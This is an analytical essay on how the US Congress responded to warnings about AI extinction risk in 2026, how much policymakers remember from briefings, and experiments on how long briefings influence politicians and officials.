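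President Trump said on 10 September that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction and worried instead about falling behind China. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, made a similar case against an emergency session on 13 September, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Johnson's view mattered more than most members' because the Speaker largely decides what the House votes on. He planned a vote on data centres instead. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that the House had only four working days left before members went home to campaign, and that some Democrats had asked Johnson to delay the break until Congress passed AI safeguards.

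*Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, would try to pass a kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. He thought passing any other AI bill before the elections "would be impossible". AI risk had become much more salient to members, but the House's agenda had hardly changed.

### What remained by December

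AI risks remained under discussion during the campaign. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* reported in October that three Democratic senators had introduced a bill on managing them. Anthropic circulated its own draft, which would let the government block a dangerous model with a judge's approval. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* noted that Congress had still not passed a federal AI law when the company confirmed on 16 October that it had circulated the draft.

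*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. In April, only 6% of senior congressional staff had expected AI and data centres to be among voters' top three issues. The staff may have been less wrong than the poll suggests, because voters can consider an issue a major factor without ranking it in their top three.

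The exit poll contains little about loss of control or extinction. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) describes candidates campaigning on lost jobs, higher electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. These concerns also got further in Congress than loss of control or extinction did. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance an energy bill that would protect electricity customers from data centres' costs.

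Bills on the most advanced AI systems moved more slowly. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence in both chambers in September. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, but Lau and colleagues report that a Democrat was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, its Republican author. Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Almost three months later, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) described several bills and drafts but no clear consensus on their core ideas.

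The surge also produced few new institutions. More than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, but a caucus is an informal group that cannot issue subpoenas or send bills to the floor. A select committee could have formal powers, but future committee chairs lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdiction. The House will decide whether to create one when it adopts its rules in January 2027. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI.

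By then members had another AI story to follow. In late October and November, a spying scandal involving the chief executive of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, raised questions about chip exports to China. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects lawmakers' promises to investigate technology companies and officials. Of the ten most recent entries on 1 December, eight concerned Nvidia, one Google and one government surveillance, and none was about AI escaping human control. Those entries date from the days when Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, so they probably exaggerate how far attention had shifted. A count of mentions of AI risk in speeches and hearings would be better evidence, but nobody appears to have published one for these months.

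Ordinary business also competed for time. Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026) quotes Politico's list of what the outgoing Congress had to finish in less than three weeks, including a deal to avoid a government shutdown, the annual defence bill and the farm bill. AI safety was not on the list, though Sanders told the Senate that same week that AI should be treated as a national emergency.

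### How well the accounts fit

Jones and Baumgartner's account fits the timing well. Coxon's message contained little new information, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement about extinction risk in 2023. Yet it drew a much broader response than the break-in had in July and August. Friction also helps explain why members produced proposals within a day but no law within three months. Posting a proposal takes minutes, but a law has to pass both chambers and avoid or survive a presidential veto. The account fits less well for the few members who had been working on these risks all summer.

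Kingdon's account better explains why nothing passed. The problem was prominent, but supporters of action had too many solutions and the politics were unfavourable. On 15 September, Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, both spoke about AI's dangers at a conference in Washington. Sanders wanted a treaty with China, whereas Bannon wanted to cut off China's AI industry, according to The Straits Times' *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare left-right alignment*. That month, OpenAI's head of global affairs used Kingdon's term when he wrote, "The AI policy window is open, for now." Control of Congress then changed in the election, but Trump can still veto its bills. If Kingdon is right, a law in 2027 will depend on whether Democrats can agree on a proposal that Trump will sign before attention moves to another subject.

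It is too early to judge Downs's account against this case. Johnson's warning about losing to China sounds like an argument from Downs's third stage, when people start to consider what they would have to give up, but interest in AI had not clearly declined by December. The 2023 surge fits better. Schumer, who then led the Senate, held nine private forums on AI. According to Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, the resulting report emphasised funding, and bills on deceptive election material, high-risk systems and personal data all failed. They partly blame the decision to hold the forums in private, while Schumer blamed Republicans. Downs would have expected interest to fade whichever explanation is right, and he would probably see 2026 as one of the revivals he described.

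The case is weak evidence for Simon's account. The account fits almost everything that happened, including the committee member who wanted someone else to learn about AI, but it would have fitted equally well if September had been quiet.

A subject can also stay on the agenda while what people say about it changes. Jones and Baumgartner's 1993 book describes how discussion of nuclear power in the United States moved from its promise to its dangers. Something similar may have happened to AI within a few weeks. Congress was still discussing it in December, but much of the discussion was about spies, chip exports and electricity bills. Some psychologists believe people have a finite pool of worry, in which case the new concerns may have pushed out the old one. Or Nvidia may have kept some members interested in AI when they would otherwise have turned to other subjects.

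A single case cannot settle this or show that Coxon caused the surge. Four days after his message, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours. Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that AI-related shares fell worldwide on the next trading day. An election was also eight weeks away. If Coxon had stayed in his job, Congress might have reacted to Amodei instead.

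The case is also interesting only because attention surged, and anyone who studies only the warnings that worked will overestimate how often warnings work. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and publicly criticised its approach to safety, for example, Congress did not react on anything like this scale. News reports also mostly record what members say in public, and an aide may have written a member's post calling for urgent action. The lesson may not apply to Westminster, where the government controls most of the timetable and persuading one minister can matter more than alarming many backbenchers.

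A better test would start with a list of AI incidents and public warnings, compiled without regard to how politicians reacted. Researchers could then count the speeches, hearings and bills about each risk during the following year. If Jones and Baumgartner are right, most items on the list should have almost no effect and a few should have very large effects, with little relation to how serious each incident was. Downs's account implies that even the largest surges should fade once members start to discuss costs. Kingdon would expect the response to depend mainly on whether a proposal was ready and the people in power wanted it.

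## What do people remember from a briefing?

A week after Bernie Sanders's private briefing in September 2026, the senators who attended probably remembered that the speakers were worried, and perhaps one striking example, but few of the figures. This is only an educated guess, based on experiments in which students memorised lists of words and online participants read about restaurants. The experiments were not designed to study policymakers, and none concerned AI risk.

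### During the briefing

Working memory is what a person can keep in mind at once. In 2001 the psychologist Nelson Cowan reviewed decades of experiments and concluded that most adults can hold about four items in it, fewer than the seven that textbooks had often given. A familiar bundle of ideas counts as one item. An MP who has helped a victim of voice cloning can hold "deepfake fraud" as a single item, while a colleague who has never come across it has to keep track of the copied voice, the phone call and the bank transfer separately. Most MPs would have the same trouble with loss of control over AI, so an adviser who explains it in six steps may lose them before the end.

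Cowan's limit applies to each moment, not to a whole meeting. Over 45 minutes people can move a good deal into long-term memory, but unevenly. In 1962 Bennet Murdock gave students lists of 10 to 40 words to recall in any order. They did best on the last few words, fairly well on the first few and worst on the middle. The last words were easy mainly because the students still had them in mind. In a 1966 experiment, Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz made people count for 30 seconds before answering, which removed the advantage of the last words but not that of the first. A legislator who goes straight from a briefing to a vote is distracted for much longer than 30 seconds.

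People also tend to remember the odd item in a list. In 1933 Hedwig von Restorff, a German psychologist, showed people lists in which one item differed in kind from the rest, such as a number among nonsense syllables. They recalled the odd item better than an item in the same place on a uniform list. This happened even when the odd item came too early for anyone to tell it was odd, so surprise cannot be the whole explanation. A more likely explanation is that the other items were easy to confuse because they resembled each other. *Distinctiveness and encoding effects in online sentence comprehension* (Hofmeister and Vasishth, 2014) describes both this kind of isolation and elaboration, or extra detail about an item, as helping recall and recognition.

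It is less clear whether the odd item harms memory for the items next to it. In 1969 Endel Tulving put the names of famous people into word lists and told participants to remember those names above all. They recalled the word just before each name less well than usual, but only when he presented the words quickly. A briefing that spends a minute or two on each risk is slower, so this harm may not occur.

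People usually forget exact wording first. Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna argue that people store a message's wording separately from its gist, or general meaning, and that the wording fades faster. In a 1967 experiment that fits this well, Jacqueline Sachs played people a recorded passage, then showed them a sentence and asked whether it had changed. Within half a minute, they missed most changes to the wording but still noticed changes to the meaning. So an MP who hears that experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 21.5% is likely to remember something like "worryingly high". If she later needs a number, she may have to reconstruct one from that impression.

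### Getting it back later

Information can be stored in memory and still be hard to recall. A retrieval cue, such as a reporter's question, brings a stored memory to mind. In 1966 Tulving and Zena Pearlstone had school students learn lists of words grouped into categories, such as animals. Students who saw the category names during the test recalled far more words than students who had only a blank page, so the second group had learned more than they could recall unaided. An aide who asks an MP, "Do you remember anything about AI?" may therefore get a much poorer answer than one who asks about voice cloning.

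Interference occurs when someone can't recall a memory because similar memories compete with it. In 1957, Benton Underwood compared earlier experiments and noticed that people forgot far more of a list overnight if they had already learned many other lists. By that logic, a select committee member at her tenth technology briefing of the year should forget more of it than a newcomer would, unless her knowledge of the subject helps her keep the briefings apart.

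Psychologists still study memory interference using short invented facts that place people in locations, such as "the lawyer is in the park". *The Connection Between Associative Memory and Semantic Similarity* (2026) summarises the usual finding that recall becomes slower and less accurate as more facts match the same cue. Similar material can also distort what people recall. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues showed participants two groups of images with different mixes of colours. Participants remembered a colour as more frequent in one group when it appeared less often in the other. Likewise, a minister's impression of how much one adviser talked about fraud might depend on how much another adviser talked about it.

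Practising recall helps people remember information for longer. In a 2006 study by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke, students read short passages, then either read them again or wrote down what they could remember. The students who reread remembered more after five minutes, but those who had practised recall remembered more after two days and after a week. Other researchers have found that people gain more if they spread their practice over several days. A minister who has to explain loss of control to a colleague the next morning, and to a committee the week after, gets this kind of practice without planning it.

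### Stories and statistics after a day

These experiments measured memory for words, images and passages, but a briefer usually cares more about beliefs. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2024) reports that a statistic's average effect on beliefs faded by 73% in a day, while a story's faded by 32%. The details of the main experiment come from an earlier version of the paper (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2022).

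In September 2022, 1,500 online participants learned about three imaginary products, each with positive and negative reviews. Their task was to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen review was positive. Every possible share of positive reviews was equally likely, so a sensible starting estimate was 50%. Participants then saw a statistic about one product, for example that 4 of 13 randomly chosen reviews were positive. For another product, they read a story that gave the verdict of a single review and described the reviewer's experience in six or seven sentences. In one story, a man called Justin gets stale-looking fish from a rude waiter and vows never to return. Participants learned nothing more about the third product.

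Participants gave their estimates immediately and again the next day. They knew in advance that the information would matter on the second day. One in ten had a chance of winning $30, and accurate estimates raised that chance. After excluding those who admitted to writing the information down, the researchers analysed 985 people who completed both parts.

The immediate estimates provide a baseline, since a story may be more or less convincing than a statistic even before anyone forgets it. Nobody learned anything new about the products overnight, so any change by the next day had to come from memory. At first, statistics moved beliefs by 20.6 percentage points on average and stories by 18.3. A day later, the statistics' effect had dropped to 5.6 points and the stories' to 12.3.

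On the second day, participants also wrote down everything they remembered about each product. They correctly recalled both the type of information they had received and whether it was positive or negative in 61% of cases for stories and 27% for statistics. Only 7% could reproduce the exact statistic, while 45% mentioned details from the story. Emotion explains little of this gap. Recall was lower when the story's details were neutral (49%) or mixed (55%), but still far better than for statistics.

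Suppose a statistic in a briefing moves an MP's estimate of some risk by 20 points, and a story moves it by 12. If these effects fade at the rates in the published paper, the statistic's effect the next day is 20 × 0.27 = 5.4 points and the story's is 12 × 0.68 = 8.2 points. At these rates, a story has more effect than the statistic the next day if its initial effect is more than about 40% of the statistic's (0.27 ÷ 0.68), or about 8 points in this example.

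The experiment had only one delay, and forgetting normally slows down over time, so it would be a mistake to repeat this multiplication for each further day. Doing so would leave 1.5 points of the statistic's effect after two days and almost nothing after a week.

Participants who remembered the information, whether it was a story or a statistic, changed their estimates very little overnight. Those who forgot it went back almost to 50%. The remaining average effect of 5.4 points therefore reflects roughly one person in four remembering the statistic and the rest behaving as if they had never heard it, rather than a typical listener keeping about a quarter of the change in her belief.

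### Why the statistics faded

Graeber and colleagues suspected that similar memories interfere with each other. Sets of review figures look alike, but few people have another memory that resembles the story of Justin and the fish. They tested this by asking 1,018 new participants to consider one, three or six products. The percentages and belief shifts here are calculated from their regression results.

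| Products | Recalled the statistic | Statistic's effect after a day | Recalled the story | Story's effect after a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 14.5 points | 87% | 12.2 points |
| 3 | 21% | 4.7 points | 75% | 9.4 points |
| 6 | 11% | 2.3 points | 70% | 11.6 points |

Recall of the statistic was about half as high among people with six products as among people with three, even though both groups received just one story and one statistic. The three extra products came with no information. With a single product, statistics and stories both kept about 70% of their effect on beliefs, so the story had no advantage. The headline result therefore does not mean that policymakers always forget numbers. An official who hears one figure about one risk may retain it reasonably well, at least for a day.

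Stories can interfere with one another too. In another experiment, participants read about a bar, a café and a restaurant. When all three stories described the interior, 37% correctly recalled the one about the bar, compared with 47% when the stories had different subjects. Similar names reduced recall even more. 40% recalled the story about Restaurant A when the other two products were Restaurant B and Restaurant C, compared with 64% when they were a bicycle and a video game. Similar names hardly affected recall of statistics, probably because so few people remembered the statistics in either case.

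People remembered statistics better when they added detail to them. When Graeber and colleagues asked people to imagine and write down a typical review to go with the figures, correct recall rose from 22% to 36%. But a policymaker who did the same with a statistic about AI might later mistake the imagined case for a real one.

A story may also need to resemble the question that prompts people to recall it, but this is less certain. The 2022 version compared an ordinary story about a bar with one that had nothing to do with bars. Recall was 47% for the ordinary story and 40% for the unrelated one, a difference that could be due to chance, and the researchers concluded that this kind of similarity mattered little. The published version presents similarity as one of the reasons people recall stories. The support for interference is consistent in both versions.

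People can also remember a story but forget the information in it that they need for a decision. Kintsch and Young put sentences that were relevant to a later decision into narratives and descriptive texts. People recalled more of the narratives overall but fewer of these sentences from them, presumably because the sentences seemed irrelevant to the plot. An MP might remember that a constituent's grandmother wired her savings to a scammer who used a cloned voice, but forget which bank check would have stopped the transfer.

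### Stories that outlast a correction

Some memorable stories about AI are wrong. In 2023 a US Air Force colonel told a conference that an AI-controlled drone had "killed" its operator in a simulation, but later said he had been describing a thought experiment. People who heard the story may have missed the correction, and those who heard both may not have returned to their earlier views.

In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) tested how well people discard a story once they know it doesn't apply. In the main experiment, 1,500 participants estimated what percentage of analysts thought well of an imaginary company, starting from 50%. They saw one analyst's verdict, either alone or with a story, which was a paragraph of praise or criticism. There was a 50% chance that the verdict concerned a different company. Participants then learned whether it did. If it did,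 their estimates should have returned to 50%, but they stayed an average of 1.3 percentage points away after a verdict alone and 4.2 points away after a verdict with a story.

Inattention is unlikely to explain the difference, which persisted when participants had to confirm that they had read the correction, and even when they knew before reading the story that it was about another company. Participants were also slightly more confident in their estimates after an irrelevant story than after an irrelevant verdict (42 versus 38 out of 100).

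When the researchers replaced the praise and criticism with bland facts about offices and products, they no longer found a statistically detectable difference. But in the earlier experiments people remembered even neutral stories much better than statistics. Perhaps any distinctive detail helps people remember a story, but only a story with a clear verdict keeps influencing them after a correction. If so, a dry but detailed case study would be memorable and do less harm if it turned out to be wrong. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

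The effect is small, and Musolff and colleagues measured it within minutes, so it could have vanished by the next day. They also used a bare verdict as the comparison rather than a real statistic. *Learning versus Unlearning* found experimentally that people adjusted their beliefs about one third less in response to a retraction than to equivalent new information. False information may therefore leave more of a trace without a story than Musolff and colleagues' results suggest. ECONtribute's *Why we prefer stories to statistics* (2026), a summary from the researchers' own institute, goes further than the study in stating that the brain processes false descriptions as if they were real experiences. The study's evidence came from how vividly participants said they could imagine the company and from their tone of voice when they described it, not from brain measurements.

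### A briefing on 24 risks

Suppose an adviser reads the Delphi study in which experts rated 24 AI risks, then prepares a briefing for an MP that lists each risk with a name, a sentence of explanation and a percentage. Extinction is number 14, and the other 23 are risks like disinformation, biased decisions and fraud. What will the MP remember a month later?

She will almost certainly have forgotten most of the list, especially the percentages, because working memory is limited, memories interfere with one another and exact details fade. Entries that resemble each other will probably merge, so that disinformation, deepfakes and loss of trust in the news become one vague worry about fake content. She should remember extinction better than the average entry because it is unlike the others.

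The formula behind Graeber and colleagues' account of interference shows how large this last effect might be. They assume that people sometimes have an exact record of what they learned. When they don't, and something prompts them to recall an item, their chance of finding the right memory is

1 ÷ (1 + the sum of its similarities to all other memories),

where a similarity of 0 means that two memories have nothing in common and 1 means that they are identical. Suppose the 23 ordinary risks have a similarity of 0.5 to one another and extinction has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. The MP's chance of recalling a given ordinary risk is 1 ÷ (1 + 22 × 0.5 + 0.1), or about 8%. Her chance of recalling extinction is 1 ÷ (1 + 23 × 0.1), or about 30%.

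If the adviser cuts the list to extinction and two ordinary risks, each ordinary risk has a 63% chance of being remembered and extinction has an 83% chance. Extinction is still ahead, but its relative lead is much smaller. A long list of similar risks mostly makes those similar risks less likely to be remembered. The similarity values are invented, so only this pattern is meaningful.

The calculation also leaves out everything the MP knew before the briefing. She has probably seen films about murderous robots and read headlines about AI doom, so extinction may be an ordinary item in her memory even though it is the odd one on the adviser's list. If ten such memories each have a similarity of 0.5 to the adviser's entry on extinction, her chance of recalling that entry drops from 30% to 12%. When asked about the briefing, she might describe the plot of a film instead. Earlier memories also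 compete with the other entries. An MP who has dealt with six cases of fraud may struggle to remember the adviser's example of it.

Some of the mechanisms conflict. Number 14 is in the middle of the list, where recall is normally worst, although in word lists people usually remember an odd item well even there. The conflict between oddness and cues is harder to resolve. Constituents' letters, bank scams and news stories will remind the MP of fraud every week, but little in her ordinary work will remind her of extinction. She might therefore name extinction first if tested that evening, but think of fraud far more often over the following year.

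An MP's estimate of the risk may also depend on whether something has reminded her of it. *Memory and Probability*, by Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues, offers a model of memory that explains why people overestimate unlikely events when reminded of them and neglect them otherwise. If the model applies here, the MP's estimate of extinction risk could be high during a television interview on the subject and close to zero when she plans her week. Both estimates could be sincere, but a survey would pick up only the first kind, because its questions would remind her of the risk.

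If people remember the gist best, a policymaker will probably remember the entry as something like "some experts think AI could kill us all", without the explanation of how.

### From the laboratory to an MP's office

Policymakers may remember more or less than the participants in these experiments did. An MP has far more meetings to remember than a student has word lists, and months often pass between a briefing and a decision, so she should forget more. But she may also care about the subject, discuss it with colleagues and hear about it again, which should make her forget less. Nobody knows which of these effects is larger overall.

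The materials were also simple. Participants had no reason to care about an imaginary restaurant and no earlier opinion of it, so those who forgot a review could go back to 50%. An MP who forgets a briefing on AI goes back to whatever she believed before, which may depend heavily on her party or her own use of chatbots. She also has to decide whether to trust the person briefing her, whereas participants in the main experiment on stories and statistics knew the reviews had been chosen at random.

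Perhaps the largest difference is that policymakers have notes and staff. Graeber and colleagues excluded people who wrote the information down, but writing things down is part of an aide's job. A minister who has forgotten the figures can still quote them correctly in a speech if an official kept the document. The experiments are therefore a better guide to what she does without notes, such as answering a reporter's question in a corridor or deciding which document to ask for.

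## How long do briefings affect what politicians and officials believe and do?

In late 2016, researchers gave Brazilian mayors a 45-minute talk about a cheap way to collect more tax. When interviewers phoned town halls 15 to 24 months later, the talk still seemed to affect what the municipalities did. Few experiments have followed policymakers for that long after a briefing. This one and the comparable trials in North America and Europe covered subjects such as taxes, veterans and health, not AI.

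### Do politicians think like everyone else?

Politicians have more practice than students or online volunteers at absorbing information quickly, so they might avoid some common mistakes. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) tested this for decisions, but not for memory, in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*. They gave several hundred legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel a set of problems in face-to-face interviews, and gave citizens the same problems online.

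One problem was a version of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's well-known puzzle about a disease that will kill 600 people if nothing is done. In the original, one response saves 200 people for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Some participants read how many people would be saved and others read how many would die, although the outcomes were the same.

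In another problem, a government had lent small businesses $500 million and recovered only $300 million or $450 million of it. Officials wanted a further $100 million and predicted that the programme would then recover everything. Participants said whether they would vote for this. The study's *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* contain the results:

| Choice | Politicians | Citizens |
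|---|---|---|
| Took the gamble after reading about lives saved | 41% | 36% |
| Took the gamble after reading about deaths | 80% | 71% |
| Voted to put more money into the loan programme | 84% | 71% |

Changing the wording shifted politicians' answers by 39 percentage points and citizens' by 35. Only 154 politicians answered this question, so the gap between the two groups could easily be due to chance. But the wording clearly affected politicians, and their experience does not seem to have protected them.

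The loan result is harder to interpret. Sheffer and colleagues see it as evidence that politicians are especially prone to the sunk-cost fallacy, continuing with something because of what it has already cost. But every participant read about a programme that had lost money, so there was no comparison with one that hadn't. Support was also slightly lower when the loss was larger. Politicians may instead like lending to small businesses, or trust officials' forecasts more than citizens do.

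The researchers also asked how large a future payoff would have to be for participants to wait two years for it. In the detailed results, politicians and citizens required almost the same payoff, and the effect of an upcoming election was not statistically significant. Yet two of the researchers wrote in Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (2018) that politicians strongly prefer immediate payoffs, especially when an election is coming. Politicians may well neglect a danger they expect in the 2040s, but this study gives little reason to think they neglect it more than their constituents do.

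If politicians respond to wording much as other people do, we can reasonably expect their memories to work similarly too. However, they made these decisions alone on a tablet or laptop, and at work they would have had advisers.

### The mayors in Brazil

For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran two experiments with the National Confederation of Municipalities, a nonpartisan body that trains and represents Brazil's local governments. In the first, 764 local officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their municipality. They could then give up lottery tickets to learn the result of a real study, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36.

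After seeing a result, the officials moved their estimates about a third (0.32) of the way towards it. Suppose a mayor expects scores to rise by 0.6 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely pupils' scores vary) and the study found a rise of 0.2. Her new estimate would be about 0.6 − 0.32 × 0.4 = 0.47. About a quarter of the officials did not change their estimates, but they could answer only in steps of 0.1, which would have hidden small changes. Officials changed their estimates more for large studies than for small ones, and they did not seem to trust welcome findings more than unwelcome ones. All of this happened within minutes, so it is not evidence about retention.

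The second experiment is more useful for that. It took place at a convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors. Hjort and colleagues randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them, by email and text message, to a session on raising local tax revenue. A local instructor showed those who came a template letter reminding people to pay their taxes, and told them how much such letters had raised payments in earlier trials. She spoke for 30 minutes, took questions for 15 and handed out a printed summary.

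Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended. Some of the others never saw the invitation because the organisers had old contact details. In 2018, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the mayors and their tax officials, and reached at least one person in 81% of the municipalities. Of the municipalities whose mayors had not been invited, 32% used tax reminders. Hjort and colleagues estimate that a mayor's attendance raised the chance that the municipality used reminders by 10.3 percentage points.

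The researchers calculated this figure by comparing all the mayors they had invited with all those they had not, then attributing the whole difference to the mayors who came. Comparing mayors who came with those who stayed away could have been misleading, because younger and university-educated mayors were more likely to attend and might have adopted reminders anyway. Multiplying the 10.3-point effect by the 37.9% attendance rate gives a difference of about 3.9 percentage points between invited and uninvited mayors. The organisers therefore had to invite about 26 mayors, of whom about 10 came, to get one more municipality to use reminders.

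This method assumes that the invitation had no effect on mayors who stayed away. The organisers later emailed those mayors a link to the summary. Few opened it, but the estimate for mayors who attended may still be slightly too high. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points.

Even if the effect is real, the research findings may not have caused it. Some mayors may have just learned that reminder letters exist, though a third of the uninvited municipalities already used them. The session may instead have drawn mayors' attention to unpaid taxes. In that case they would be expected to try other remedies too, but Hjort and colleagues found no increase in financial incentives for paying on time. They could not rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked equally well. They also could not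 tell whether the letters had displaced another useful policy.

Beliefs had changed as well. The instructor had told her audience that reminders raised tax payments by 12%. Interviewers asked mayors and officials what the effect would be in their own municipality. In the uninvited group, answers differed from 12% by an average of 7 percentage points. Attendance reduced this gap by 1.4 points, or 20%.

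The talk might have affected policy for two years even if the mayors remembered it for only a week. Once a mayor has told the tax office to send reminders, the office can keep sending them after he has forgotten why. Officials who send reminders can also see roughly how well they work, which would improve the officials' estimates even if nobody had told them the figure.

### Legislators in the United States

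In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) studied briefings he gave himself as an intern for a bipartisan caucus on veterans' affairs in an unnamed US state legislature. All 76 legislators he asked for a one-to-one meeting agreed. For each legislator, he randomly chose four of 16 veterans' bills and went through a short report on each bill, covering the problem, the current law, the proposed change and its cost.

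Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he had briefed them on and 8.1% of the others. A cosponsor formally adds their name to a colleague's bill. His 76 meetings covered 304 combinations of a legislator and a bill, and legislators cosponsored the bill in 41 of them. At the 8.1% rate, they would have cosponsored in about 25 cases anyway, which leaves about 16 additional cosponsorships, or roughly one for every five meetings.

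An advocate with no comparison group would have counted all 41. García Martínez's records of parliamentarians who supported ControlAI's campaign after a briefing also lack a comparison group, so nobody can tell how many, if any, would have signed without a meeting.

One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error, and Zelizer criticised the bill in his report. The sponsor corrected the error after the briefings. In the vote, 93% of the legislators whom Zelizer had not briefed on the bill supported it, but support was about 17 percentage points lower among those he had briefed. Their doubts seem to have outlasted the error, much as belief in false stories persists after a correction in laboratory studies. This is weak evidence, however, because it comes from one bill that Zelizer picked out afterwards.

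*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) reports that the briefings mainly won over legislators who were already inclined to support a bill, which moved the two sides further apart. But Zelizer's dissertation also describes an experiment in which first-term legislators from both parties discussed randomly chosen bills as a group, and support rose most among legislators outside the sponsor's party. Perhaps hearing colleagues discuss a bill reassures legislators in a way that a visit from an intern does not.

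A briefing can also affect people who never received it. Zelizer repeated his experiment a year later and combined the results. When he briefed one legislator on a bill, an officemate who had not been briefed on it also became more likely to support it. This effect was nearly 80% as large as that of a briefing, but it appeared only for bills that reached the full chamber. Legislators may therefore have asked or copied a colleague when they needed to take a position. If so, some did not need to remember the information themselves because they knew who had it.

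Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021) tested longer-lasting contact with the US Congress in *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*. They randomly assigned congressional offices either to work with researchers on child and family policy or to receive no such help. The experiment included 96 offices, according to *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* in Issues in Science and Technology. Penn State, the university behind the project, says it aimed to answer the offices' own questions quickly. There was demand for this help. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that researchers received 79 separate requests in an earlier pilot with ten offices.

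Offices that received help later said that they valued research more for understanding issues, and the bills they introduced used it more. Politeness may partly explain what staff said. The change in the bills is more convincing, but a bill can cite research without being shaped by it. *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence based policymaking* (Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues, 2024) found that people in Congress mostly use science to support positions they already hold.

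The SCOPE trial covered many more politicians but briefed each one much less intensively. Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023, *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*) selected about 4,000 state legislators on health committees. Over roughly a year during the COVID-19 pandemic, they sent three quarters of them up to 75 emails from named researchers, each with a link to a short fact sheet. They counted the legislators' social media posts about COVID-19 that contained research language, such as "evidence-based" or references to risk factors.

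Legislators who received the emails wrote 24% more of these posts, after a statistical adjustment for the many legislators who wrote none. Before the adjustment, they averaged 1.59 posts over 16 months, against 1.36 in the comparison group, or about one extra post for every four legislators. Scott and colleagues did not check whether the posts were accurate. The emails contained some of the terms the researchers counted, so a legislator could have repeated a phrase without thinking much about it.

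Legislators who received the emails wrote fewer posts about producing new research. The study's abstract gives the reduction as 31%, but the detailed results give a ratio of 0.31, which means 69% fewer. Scott and colleagues suggest that these legislators may have felt enough research already existed.

The trial provides little evidence about retention. The count began with the first email and ended about three months after the last one, so the legislators were still receiving reminders for most of that time.

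### Written briefs and training

A written policy brief is cheaper than a meeting, but it may mostly help people who have not made up their minds. Penelope Beynon and colleagues ran a three-month trial with 807 people, some of whom read a brief about farming programmes and child nutrition. The brief helped people without an opinion to form one but did little to change existing opinions. The trial is limited in what it can show about ministers or MPs because the sample also included researchers and charity workers, and because participants reported their own later actions.

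Another approach is to teach politicians how to judge evidence on any subject. In *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking*, Pereira and Zelizer (2026) offered local politicians in Germany, Switzerland and the UK a two-hour online course. Everyone who registered chose a date without knowing the topic, and the researchers randomly assigned them to a session on using evidence or one on citizens' assemblies. This makes the comparison fair, because both groups were equally keen on training.

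The course improved politicians' statistical literacy and made them willing to pay more for evidence, though political pressures still affected how they used it. The 3,500 elected officials in the paper's title come from a separate survey of 3,521 local politicians, and only 150 took part in the training trial. The researchers filed the trial's public registration 18 months after it ended and gave neither the size of the effects nor the delay before measuring them, so nobody can tell whether the lessons lasted until they publish both.

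### Why some briefings have more effect

Ranking these trials by effect size would be misleading because they measured such different things. For example, a municipality that sends tax reminders has done more than a legislator who writes an extra social media post. But several features probably help to explain the results.

Reminder letters were easy for the mayors to adopt. They are inexpensive and not politically sensitive, a Brazilian mayor can introduce them without asking a legislature, and the instructor supplied a template. The timing was also good, since the mayors were about to start four-year terms. Hjort and colleagues deliberately chose a policy that was easy to adopt, and they warn that changing beliefs may achieve less when a policy is expensive, technical or controversial.

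The hosts probably mattered too. The mayors heard about the letters at their own association's convention, in a session that the organisers presented as a joint effort with Columbia and Harvard. Zelizer worked for a caucus with members from both parties and told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills. Politicians might have been less receptive to the same information from a think tank or a company. None of these trials compared a trusted host with a distrusted one, so this is a guess.

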